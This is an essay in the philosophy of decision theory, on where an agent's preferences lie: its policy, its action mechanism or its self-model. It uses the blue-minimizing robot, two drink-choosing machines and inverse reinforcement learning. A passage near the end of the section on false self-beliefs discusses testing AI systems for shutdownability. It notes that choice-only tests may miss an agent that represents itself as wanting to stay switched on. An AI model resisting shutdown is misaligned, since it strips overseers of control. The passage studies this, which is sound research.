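# Preferences and Mechanisms in Agents That Model Themselves

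## Preferences, mechanisms and self-models

A preference, in decision theory, is a ranking of one option or outcome above another. An agent is anything that selects actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Some agents also have a self-model, a part that represents the agent itself, including what it will do or what it wants. At least two things in such an agent could count as its preferences: the mechanism that selects its actions and the wants listed in its self-model. The two often agree. How they are related, and how to interpret cases where they disagree, is a problem for the philosophy of decision theory and for agent foundations, a field that tries to describe mathematically what an agent is.

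### The blue-minimizing robot

A thought experiment shows how the candidates differ. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. Its program consists only of the following steps. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera over the scene and computes the average red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the scene that corresponds to the blue area, and then continues moving.

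Someone who watched the robot for an afternoon would conclude that it destroys blue objects, and would probably guess at a purpose. They might guess that surgeons use it on cancer cells marked with blue dye, or that a security agency built it to fight men in blue uniforms. They could then easily conclude that the robot wants there to be less blue in the world.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a gray projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. An agent trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. The robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, to no effect, every time it visits. Next, Alexander fits the robot's camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this, because its program contains nothing about lenses, and it does not compensate afterwards. It keeps firing at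 whatever registers as blue, which now means yellow objects.

Alexander's last and most relevant addition is a side module with human-level intelligence but no access to the robot's source code, so it can learn about the robot only by watching it act. From the robot's early behavior, the module might well conclude, like the human observer, that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. Teaching the module how holograms work does not change where the laser points. Once the lens is on, the module notices that it is shooting yellow things, may be horrified, and wonders why it can no longer bring itself to pursue its goal.

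When the robot faces a yellow bucket and a blue bucket with the lens in place, its laser destroys the yellow one and spares the blue one. Someone who had seen only the robot's recent behaviour would say that it prefers a world without yellow. If the module's belief about itself has not changed, it still believes that it would rather see the blue bucket gone. The firing rule supports neither ranking, because it contains a threshold for a pixel value and does not refer to buckets or to the amount of any colour in the world. So in this scenario, the pattern in the behaviour, the rule that produces the behaviour and the module's belief about what it wants all differ from one another.

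The accounts also differ in how well they predict. If someone takes the lens off, the newcomer wrongly expects more shots at yellow. The module's account of its wants fits the robot's behavior again, but only because the scene is once more like those in which the module formed that account. The firing rule predicts correctly with the lens on or off.

Alexander concludes that the mistake began with calling the robot a blue-minimizer. He thinks that redefining its goal to fit its behavior, for example as minimizing whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except holograms, would be overfitting. In his words, the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anyone had the goal of minimizing blue, it was the agency that commissioned the robot.

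His readers found the case less settled. Wei Dai proposed a robot that behaves the same way but works differently inside. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and gives a negative score to the existence of blue cells. This robot does have a ranking inside the process that selects its actions. But the real world is not a grid of coloured cells, so it is unclear what the robot wants from it. Even a full examination of the mechanism may therefore fail to reveal a preference about anything real. Another reader answered that this difficulty need not trouble humans, who have additional structure that one can ask what it wants. A third imagined a robot that gives thoughtful, modest answers to that question and then goes back to shooting blue objects.

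That exchange is about how much authority a self-report has, which the thought experiment cannot settle. Alexander stipulated that his module has no influence on the laser, so the story shows that what an agent says it wants can differ from what causes its actions. We need other evidence to determine how far this happens in people or existing machines.

### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". They are evaluations because they concern value rather than fact, subjective because they belong to an agent, and comparative because they set one item against another. Philosophers disagree about whether a preference is a pattern in choices or a state that causes them. The firing rule looks like a poor candidate for a preference under the encyclopedia's description,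 since it compares a pixel value with a threshold and does not compare outcomes.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, such an assignment exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. A complete ranking covers every pair of options. In a transitive ranking, if B ranks at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then C ranks at least as high as A. A theorist can therefore write down a utility function for an agent with such a ranking, even if the numbers don't exist anywhere inside the agent.

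When outcomes are uncertain, decision theorists weight each utility by its probability and add up the results, and the total is the expected utility of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the case of a walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of

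0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4,

which is less than 5, so she should take it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. With utilities of 4, 2 and 8 in place of 5, 0 and 10, the walker ranks the three outcomes just as before, yet leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4.

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of inputs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat a deterministic policy as a function from histories to actions, where a history lists all the agent's past actions and everything it received in return. The blue-minimizing robot has an unusually simple policy, because whether it fires depends only on the current camera image.

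The action-producing mechanism is the physical or computational process inside the agent that selects its actions. Different mechanisms can produce the same policy. An engineer could replace the robot's threshold test with a table that pairs every possible camera image with a command, and if the table were correct, the policy would not change. Errors would affect the two mechanisms differently, however. One wrong number in the threshold test would change the response to a great many images, while one wrong entry in the table would change the response to a single image. A "pattern in behaviour" can mean either the conduct someone has observed so far or the whole policy, which covers everything the robot would do in any circumstances. The newcomer with the two buckets had only the observed conduct. Someone who knew the whole policy would predict every shot correctly but might still not know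 the mechanism.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In the hologram room, the robot's shots no longer remove anything blue, but it keeps shooting in the same way, so the robot by itself doesn't meet this definition. Its designers might, since an agency that learned its targets had bought hologram projectors would presumably rewrite the program. This fits Alexander's view that the goal was the agency's all along.

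The side module is a self-model, but it learns about the robot's workings only through their visible results, and nothing it concludes alters the firing rule. The computer scientist Pattie Maes describes the opposite arrangement in *Computational reflection*. She calls a system causally connected to what it represents if a change in either the representation or the thing represented leads to a corresponding change in the other. Her example is a program that steers a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves to match. Maes calls a system reflective when it reasons about itself through a causally connected representation.

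A causally connected self-model changes when the mechanism changes, and changes to the self-model also alter the mechanism. If Alexander's module had been of this kind, its belief that it should be shooting blue things would have rewritten the firing rule soon after the lens went on. Maes holds that such a system always accurately represents the aspects of itself that it represents at all. This follows from her definition but doesn't show which systems meet it. She adds that no representation contains complete information about its object, and that a system must be unable to modify some kernel of itself if it is to keep running.

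A low-level description represents the agent in terms of its smallest working parts, such as memory bits, neurons or particles. For the robot, it would list the state of every circuit, including those in the side module. The threshold would appear as a string of bits, and the module's belief that it hates blue would appear, if at all, as a much longer string with no label.

### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

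Much of the classical theory of rational action has no place for a self-model. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Embedded Agency*, using two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he doesn't need to think about himself because nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she acts in, and the action she is about to choose is itself a fact about that world.

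The standard mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate (strictly, every one that a program can approximate from below), assigns each a probability, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Its actions depend on what it observes, but its policy is fixed, and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it is outside the class of things it can reason about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second agent running AIXI, the true environment is outside the class that the first AIXI considers, so the first AIXI has no correct hypothesis about its environment.

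An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such an agent has four features: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of everything else.

The blue-minimizing robot is embedded, meaning it is physically part of its environment, so a prankster with a lens can change what it shoots. One of Alexander's readers said that a robot whose real aim was never to register blue again could look for a mirror and laser its own camera. Alexei cannot do this, because his eyes are outside the game he is playing.

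AIXI's preference is easy to locate. Rewards come from the environment, the agent is defined by a formula that maximizes their expected sum, and it has no beliefs about itself that could conflict with that formula. Emmy's case is harder because she is too small to hold an exact model of a world that includes her, so her beliefs about her own workings must leave something out. She will also take only one action, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes it unclear what it means for her to choose a better action than the others. An agent that can read its own source code has further trouble working out what would happen if it acted otherwise.

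### Three questions

It is an open question where a preference is located in an embedded agent with a self-model. It might be in the policy, the mechanism behind the policy, the self-model, or a relation between the mechanism and the self-model, such as the causal connection Maes described. These options give different answers for the robot, but they might partly merge in an agent whose self-model helps steer its actions.

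A related question is whether a complete low-level description of an agent already contains its self-model. In one sense it must, because the robot's side module is made of circuits and the description includes every circuit. But a reader would still have to work out that certain bits amount to a belief about the robot, and it is debatable whether the facts that justify this interpretation are in the description or come from elsewhere. According to Demski and Garrabrant, a related open problem is how an agent can hold models of the same world at several levels of description and move between them.

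Attributing a preference to an agent may explain its behaviour or only summarise it. For Alexander's robot, "It fired because it wants less blue" is a summary of past shots that fails as soon as the scene changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a kind of judgment that explains choice. They have people in mind, and their view may not apply to a robot like this one.

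Philosophical argument can show which answers to these questions are consistent, and theorems can show what follows from exact assumptions. Thought experiments can show that two things are separable in principle, and formal agent models can show how an agent would act if they were separate. Built systems can show that a given design is possible. Experiments on people, animals and language models are needed to find out how the parts are connected in agents that already exist.

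## Whether preferences cause choices or summarise them

Two machines each pick a drink every morning from whichever of coffee, tea and cocoa the kitchen has in stock. One of them, the calculator, stores a score for taste: 5 for coffee, 4 for tea and 2 for cocoa. On days with an important meeting, it subtracts a caffeine penalty of 4 for coffee, 1 for tea and 0 for cocoa. It picks the available drink with the highest total. On an ordinary day it ranks coffee first, tea second and cocoa third. On a meeting day the totals are 1 for coffee, 3 for tea and 2 for cocoa, so it ranks tea first, cocoa second and coffee third.

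The other machine, the table reader, contains no scores. Its memory holds eight rows, one for each situation in which it has a choice (any two of the drinks or all three, with or without a meeting). An engineer filled in each row with the drink the calculator picks in that situation, so the two machines have the same policy. Whether they have the same preferences depends on what a preference is, which economists and philosophers have argued about since the end of the nineteenth century.

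### Preferences as patterns of choice

The behavioural interpretation, which comes from economics, holds that to ascribe a preference is only to describe actual or possible choices. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, recounts how Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" from the theory of the consumer. Samuelson placed one restriction on choices, that someone who takes basket A over basket B does not also take B over A, and tried to derive from it what earlier economists had derived from preferences. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, he could not derive all of it, and Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that further restrictions on choice supply the rest. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists now use such functions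 to predict unobserved choices, and representation theorems state when an agent's choices fit one.

Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that the term "revealed preference", which Samuelson introduced in 1948, is ambiguous. An economist who uses it may hold that choices are the only evidence about preferences, or that preferences are nothing beyond the choices themselves. The second claim is much stronger, and only it amounts to behaviourism. Someone who accepts just the first can still believe that the calculator and the table reader have different preferences and that the difference can never be detected from their choices.

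Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the stronger claim in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, quotes their definition, by which a person prefers x to y "if and only if, given the opportunity, the individual would choose x over y". In their view, economic models should describe and predict choices without addressing the psychology behind them. They hold that only evidence about choices should count for or against a model, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. By this standard, the two machines have the same preferences, and economists have no reason to distinguish between them.

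Most philosophers have resisted the behavioural interpretation because they want decision theory, like everyday explanation, to give the beliefs and desires that caused an action and made it reasonable. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, accepts that aim but argues that it favours the behavioural interpretation. In her example, a flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available each day. He explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the day she had tea. In a decision model with only two outcomes, "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea", her choices are inconsistent. To make them consistent, he has to write the meeting, the caffeine and perhaps the availability of milk into the outcomes. The model then contains preferences over very detailed outcomes,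 while his explanation used a general liking for coffee and a general wish to stay calm.

For Thoma, the general attitudes explain choices, and preferences don't. When a child swaps one picture card for another and says she did it because she preferred the new card, the adults learn almost nothing. They wanted to know whether the card completes a set, helps in a later game or is just prettier. An observer can work out such reasons from a pattern of choices across many situations, and the pattern is equally useful if the preferences in the model are nothing more than choices. Treating preferences as mental states would help only when someone chooses against her preference, and then the preference doesn't explain her choice.

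Thoma adds that people often have no mental state that matches the detailed preference. Someone half awake who makes coffee because she likes the taste has probably never formed an attitude to drinking coffee on a day without a meeting, when she is not running late and there is enough left for the flatmate. She still acts for a reason, and she would have made tea if there had been a meeting. Some process in her may weigh taste against nerves, but Thoma sees no gain in supposing that it produces an attitude which then produces the choice, when it could produce the choice directly. A mentalist who requires such an attitude has to exclude these people from decision theory, along with the rats and pigeons whose behaviour the theory fits.

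The two machines raise a difficulty for this argument. An observer of either one would notice that caffeine counts against a drink on meeting days, and might infer something like a wish for calm. In the calculator, a single component corresponds to that wish: the caffeine penalty, which applies on every meeting day, whatever is in stock. The table reader has no such component, and any concern about nerves was the engineer's. Thoma can answer that a mentalist observer would make the same mistake. But the general attitudes can explain anything only if they are real parts of the mechanism, so her argument moves the causal question from the detailed preferences to the attitudes underneath them.

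An older objection to revealed preference is that choices also depend on beliefs. In Guala's example, Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better, so the two men make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. An economist can infer Tony's preference from his choice only by knowing what he believes, and can infer his belief only by knowing what he prefers. Thoma responds by describing the options as the agent sees them. Vesuvio was then never one of Tony's options, so his choice doesn't reveal how he ranks it. The reply works, but it relies on one mental notion, belief, to avoid relying on another, preference. It also means that an observer who sees both men enter the same restaurant cannot tell what either of them chose.

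Moscati reports a further difficulty for behaviourists. Game theorists assign each player preferences over outcomes that depend on what the other players do, and a player never chooses among those outcomes. Behaviourists must either drop such preferences or appeal to choices that nobody could make.

### Preferences as causes

The mentalist interpretation treats preferences as real inner states that help to cause choices. Dietrich and List compare them to electrons. Physicists can't see an electron directly, only the trail of vapour it leaves in a cloud chamber. They believe in electrons because their best theories refer to them and they have no independent reason to doubt those theories. Economists' best theories of decision refer to preference rankings and utility functions, so by the same standard economists should accept, at least provisionally, that something real corresponds to them.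 They can do so even though their main evidence is choices, just as archaeologists can theorise about how people lived from little more than pots and ruins.

This argument depends on the claim that the best theories refer to preferences. Moscati objects that one respectable family of theories, begun by Herbert Simon and developed by Gerd Gigerenzer, explains decisions by simple rules of thumb, without preferences. If theories of both kinds are among the best, we cannot use the argument to determine which entities are in the decision maker's head. The table reader is an extreme case of an agent that works by rules, although a theory that attributed a score to it would predict all its choices.

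A more direct argument for mentalism is that a redescription of choices cannot explain them. Beck gives the example of someone who orders the vegetarian dish. If preferring the dish is just choosing it, then "I ordered it because I preferred it" means "I ordered it because I ordered it", and no event causes itself. A behaviourist can reply that the order belongs to a long series of meatless meals, and that learning it fits the series is informative. The economist Ian Little, whom Thoma quotes, made this point in 1949 with the example of a map of England, which explains the terrain although the mapmaker drew it from the terrain alone.

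The calculator and the table reader respond differently to changes inside them, as do the robot's threshold test and the table that could replace it. Deleting the caffeine penalty alters three of the calculator's eight picks at once, while the engineer would have to rewrite three separate rows to make the same change in the table reader. If the kitchen starts to stock a fourth drink, the calculator needs two new numbers, one for taste and one for caffeine, while the table reader needs fourteen new rows. A summary of the original eight picks predicts none of these differences. The redescription argument therefore succeeds against anyone who uses the summary to explain how an agent will respond to changes inside it. It has much less force against someone who only wants to forecast what an unaltered agent will do.

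Dietrich and List think that evidence beyond choices can often distinguish agents who choose alike. In an example they take from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one once the large one has gone. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may have complicated preferences about apples in company, or may simply follow a rule of politeness. Both explanations fit the choices, but they differ in what they imply about the guest's thoughts, the guest's honest answer to "why that one?", and perhaps the guest's behaviour on other occasions. Dietrich and List conclude that there is a fact about which explanation is correct, and that verbal reports, physiology and brain recordings can all provide evidence about it.

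Dietrich and List's view doesn't settle whether both machines have preferences. They rely on a mild form of functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, and the role of a preference is to motivate action. The table as a whole plays that role, because it determines which drink is chosen in each situation. If this is enough, the machines share a ranking of drinks for each kind of day. If the role also requires separate states that compete with each other, as taste and caffeine do in the calculator, then only the calculator has preferences. Either way, Dietrich and List can say that a model which adds up scores is homeomorphic for the calculator, meaning that it matches the inner process as well as the output, but paramorphic for the table reader, meaning that it matches only the output.

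The undemanding reading of functionalism is close to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which an observer may attribute beliefs and desires to a system if doing so predicts its behaviour well. Beck regards the lack of demands as a strength. He argues that functionalism shares the advantages behaviourists claim for their own approach, which are that it avoids disputed psychology, applies to many kinds of agent and keeps economics separate from neuroscience. He also rejects Thoma's argument from detailed outcomes. She holds that everyday psychology determines which causal roles count as mental, and he thinks she makes problematic assumptions about what it means for a role to define a state. Functionalists still need to answer the causal exclusion argument, according to which an agent's physical workings are already sufficient to cause its actions, so its preferences play no causal role.

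### Dispositions with many causal bases

Guala thinks that functionalism settles the dispute too easily. If a preference counts as mental merely because it moves an agent, then economists have been talking about mental states all along without knowing it, and it is hard to see why so many of them object. He proposes instead that a preference is a belief-dependent disposition. An agent has one if its causal properties make it behave in a certain way given certain beliefs and circumstances. A disposition is more than a record of past behaviour. Salt that never touches water is still soluble, because of something about the salt. But people could call salt soluble long before anyone had heard of ions, because the word doesn't specify what makes salt dissolve.

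The causal basis of a preference can vary even within one person. In another of Guala's examples, Tony falls ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time he could eat it, a gut feeling stops him. Later he feels nothing, but he remembers the illness and decides against the pizza. Eventually he avoids it out of habit. Guala ascribes the same preference to him throughout, although by the end Tony is more like the table reader than the calculator.

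The basis of a preference need not be psychological. Guala describes a buyer comparing three cars, which rank from best to worst as X, Y, Z on comfort; Z, X, Y on speed; and Y, Z, X on price. To save effort, the buyer takes from each pair the car that wins on two of the three counts, and so prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is a circle. A hiring committee of three can produce the same kind of circle by voting on candidates two at a time, even if every member's ranking is transitive. A psychologist might find a way to remove the buyer's circle, which comes from a mental shortcut, but removing the committee's requires changing the voting rules.

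Guala's account implies that the machines have the same preferences, with different causal bases. This seems the most natural description of the case. On this account, a preference is more than a list of picks, because each machine has properties that make it pick as it does, and explaining those properties is a job for engineers. But the preference itself explains very little about how a choice comes about. Guala accepts this, and recalls Molière's joke about how useless it is to say that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to make people sleep.

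The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives human preferences more content, taking them to be total comparative evaluations, which rank alternatives by everything the person finds relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. Moscati agrees with Erik Angner's objection that there is little sign of such demanding judgements in economists' practice. Hausman has answered that such an evaluation may be careless or rest on a whim, and that the complete and consistent rankings of economic theory are idealizations nobody achieves. He also resists the appeal to hypothetical choices. A person who has never faced a choice between toast and bran flakes may be disposed to take the toast if she comes to believe that both are on offer, and Hausman holds that such a disposition is already a mental preference.

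Hausman concedes to Guala, however, that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of belief-dependent dispositions, though with a different causal basis from human ones. A mentalist view then applies only to human preferences. So the two machines may share dispositions, but Hausman's account of evaluations covers neither of them. It does cover people who resemble them. Suppose Anna weighs taste against nerves each morning, while Ben follows a card with eight rows that his doctor filled in. If Ben thinks the drink on the card is better, all things considered, he shares Anna's ranking. But if he would follow any card the doctor gave him, his evaluation is about doing as the doctor says, even though he has so far drunk exactly what Anna drank.

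The right interpretation may also depend on what the theory is for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that mentalism is better for describing agents, but that normative decision theory, which concerns how agents ought to choose, needs the behaviouristic interpretation. Mentalists regard utilities and degrees of belief as psychologically real, while behaviourists regard them as mere representations of an agent's preferences. A theorist describing the machines would therefore credit only the calculator with utilities. A theorist judging whether their choices are consistent could write down the same utility function for both, and would have to reach the same verdict on both.

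### Agents with false beliefs about what they want

Suppose the table reader also has a self-model that ranks coffee first, tea second and cocoa last every day. This ranking is correct except on meeting days. If the self-model doesn't affect the drinks, like the side module in Alexander's robot, the behavioural view still implies that the machines have the same preferences, though one of them has a false belief. Thoma's concession about beliefs doesn't change this, because it concerns how an agent sees its options, and the table reader registers the stock and the calendar correctly. Guala's account gives the same result. So does functionalism, since a state that only represents a ranking doesn't motivate anything. Dietrich and List would count a report of the belief as evidence about the preference, but here that evidence would be misleading.

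The verdict changes if preferences are judgements the agent can consciously access, which Thoma describes as arguably the standard view among philosophical decision theorists. A person might sincerely judge that coffee is better, all things considered, even before a meeting, and then make tea. On this view she is hardly mistaken about her preference, because the judgement is the preference, and she has acted against it. Two people could then make all the same choices but have different preferences, purely because their judgements differ.

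Even an agent whose self-model plays no part in its own choices can act on that model by telling someone else what it wants. If the owner asks the table reader what it wants and then makes the drink for it, the table reader will get coffee on a meeting day, though it would have picked tea for itself. A behaviourist who counts both the answer and the pick as choices can make them consistent only by including in each option whether the table reader picks the drink or tells the owner what it wants, just as Thoma's flatmate had to include the meeting.

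A causally connected self-model makes a difference on every view of preferences. Suppose the table reader rewrites its rows once a month to match its self-model. Three of the eight rows change, the machine starts to pick coffee before meetings, and its false belief about itself becomes true. An observer who recorded its drinks would say that its preferences changed that day. But the monthly rewriting was part of its policy from the start, so the two machines never had the same policy, although nobody had watched them for long enough to see the difference.

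People who build and test agents have to choose among these meanings. Elliott Thornley and colleagues define preference behaviourally in their work on shutdownable agents, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025. A shutdownable agent is an AI system that does not resist being switched off. The definition suits this purpose because resistance is behaviour. A tester can offer an agent choices and record what it does, without first deciding whether a trained network contains anything like the calculator's scores. The definition leaves out the mechanism, though, so these tests cannot distinguish agents that choose alike in the test but would choose differently after more training or in an unfamiliar setting. It also leaves out the self-model. An agent that represented itself as wanting to stay switched on but would never act accordingly would have no such preference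 under this definition. If the self-model later began to affect its actions, a tester who had looked only at choices would have had no warning.

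## What behaviour alone can show about preferences

A tester who recorded an agent's choices for long enough could at best learn its whole policy. The calculator and the table reader have the same policy but different mechanisms, so nobody can infer the mechanism from the policy. Preferences might be easier to infer. Several theorems seem to show how to derive them from behaviour, but all rely on assumptions that no amount of behaviour can confirm.

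### Utilities derived from choices

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, considered an agent that ranks lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a known probability. They required the ranking to be complete and transitive, and to meet two further conditions. If the agent ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank some lottery between A and C equal to B. If it ranks A above B, it must still do so when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. They proved that any such ranking has a utility function for which the agent ranks one lottery above another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

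Suppose the calculator can also choose gambles, which it scores by their average. On an ordinary day it scores coffee 5, tea 4 and cocoa 2, and the kitchen offers it either tea or the roll of a die that gives coffee on some faces and cocoa on the others. With coffee on five faces, the gamble averages (5 × 5 + 1 × 2) / 6 = 4.5, and the calculator takes it. With coffee on three faces, the average is 3.5, and it takes the tea. With coffee on four faces, the average is 4, the same as tea, and it tosses a coin. An observer who sees only these choices can set the utility of coffee at 1 and of cocoa at 0, and infer from the tie that tea has a utility of 2/3. These utilities are the stored scores on a different scale.

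The engineer then gives the table reader a row for every such gamble and records in each row what the calculator does. The observer's method again yields 1, 2/3 and 0, but nothing in the table reader corresponds to these numbers.

Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to agents that are not given probabilities. His agent ranks acts whose results depend on facts it is unsure of, such as tomorrow's weather. If the ranking meets a longer list of conditions, it determines a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome.

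Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that these theorems cannot tell us what an agent believes or wants. Such a theorem shows only that we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility, just as we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes starts out maximising expected utility. He then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences among options, so he no longer maximises expected utility. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, because his preferences are its only input.

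Using the theorem to describe a mind therefore requires the further assumption that the numbers match the agent's real beliefs and desires. If this is an empirical claim about people, Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people reliably violate the condition that a preference between two options should stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. A defender can always save the theory by including the pleasure of a bargain, or any passing impulse, in the utilities. But then utility is just whatever part of a preference belief doesn't explain, and we learn very little from the claim that people maximise it.

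The defender could instead stipulate that "utility" means the number the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we would then need a reason to care about utility. Their example of Jones challenges Okasha's view that a theory of how agents ought to choose needs only behaviouristic utilities. Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of old whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. His behaviour fits the utility function of a consistent puritan, so a theory that requires only such a fit does not imply that he chose wrongly.

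Their argument shows only that a successful fit to an agent's choices doesn't justify a claim about how the agent works internally, whether the agent is a person, a pigeon or a language model. An agent can still have the utilities a theorem assigns, as the calculator does, up to a change of scale.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Real people make mistakes, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent, so an observer who wants to know their aims has to separate those aims from their errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether behaviour contains enough information to do this. They work in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and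 here it represents what the agent wants.

They model a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and forgetfulness. They also assume that the observer already knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so watching longer would add nothing. The observer must find a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy.

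Suppose an agent has two possible actions, taking coffee and taking tea, and always takes coffee. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How the planner picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward | coffee |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward | coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | takes coffee whatever the rewards are | coffee |

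The three pairs describe an agent that likes coffee and chooses it, one that dislikes coffee and always chooses badly, and one that doesn't care and follows a fixed routine. If tea's reward rose to 2, only the rational planner would switch to tea. But the observer can't change the reward, and all three pairs produce the same behaviour. A host who wanted to please the agent would serve coffee if the rational pair were correct and tea if the anti-rational one were.

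The indifferent planner also shows that, in general, behaviour alone rules out no reward function. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this result with an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its conduct at least half as bad as the worst possible conduct.

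Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that fit, but this does not rule out the anti-rational and indifferent pairs, which are about as simple as a pair can be. The standard measure of an object's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Given any pair that fits, a program can generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that generates the policy also needs only a few extra lines to produce any of the pairs in the table. For the rational pair, those lines define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that takes the maximum. All three pairs are therefore within a few lines of the minimum length.

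A description that most people would accept is probably longer. The simple rational pair treats everything a person does as what she wanted, including leaving the house without her keys. A sensible pair has to say which actions are errors and how large they are. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, because an exact definition of a "sensible" pair would solve most of the problem.

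Simplicity provably cannot distinguish a sensible pair of planner and reward function from the pair with both reversed. Reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back takes only a couple of lines of code, so a pair containing a person's real aims is almost as simple as one containing their exact opposites. The result depends on the programming language, since a language could be designed to express the sensible pair as a single symbol, but it holds in any language that expresses basic operations briefly. Taking running time into account doesn't help distinguish the pairs either.

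An assumption about the planner or the reward would help, provided it does not come from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that people are noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. An agent with rewards of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea would then choose coffee about 73 per cent of the time, and an observer who saw mostly coffee would correctly infer that the agent prefers it. The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because an observer relying on it would take the mistake for a desire. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

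Looking inside the agent may also help show what it prefers. In their example, Alice has a poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and Bob has been betting as if he has them. She calls. She may want the money, or she may be romantically interested in Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. If her brain ran a procedure that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was above one half, she would seem to want the money. If it estimated the chance from Bob's manner and called when the chance was below one half, she would seem to be interested in Bob. But this works only if we are right about which parts of the procedure represent the cards, Bob's manner and the chance of winning.

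The calculator has a version of the same problem. An engineer could rewrite it to store −5 for coffee, −4 for tea and −2 for cocoa, and to pick the lowest number. Most people would probably say that the engineer had reversed the scale, so that lower numbers now mark preferred drinks, rather than that the machine now dislikes coffee and fails to avoid it. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what the numbers are for, and someone with only a printout of the memory would have to make the same judgement.

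Asking the agent what it wants doesn't avoid the difficulty. Speaking is an action, so the complete policy already includes every answer the agent would give, and the anti-rational planner with reversed rewards gives the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Accepting a self-report as true requires another normative assumption, that the agent's self-model is accurate.

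### The intentional stance

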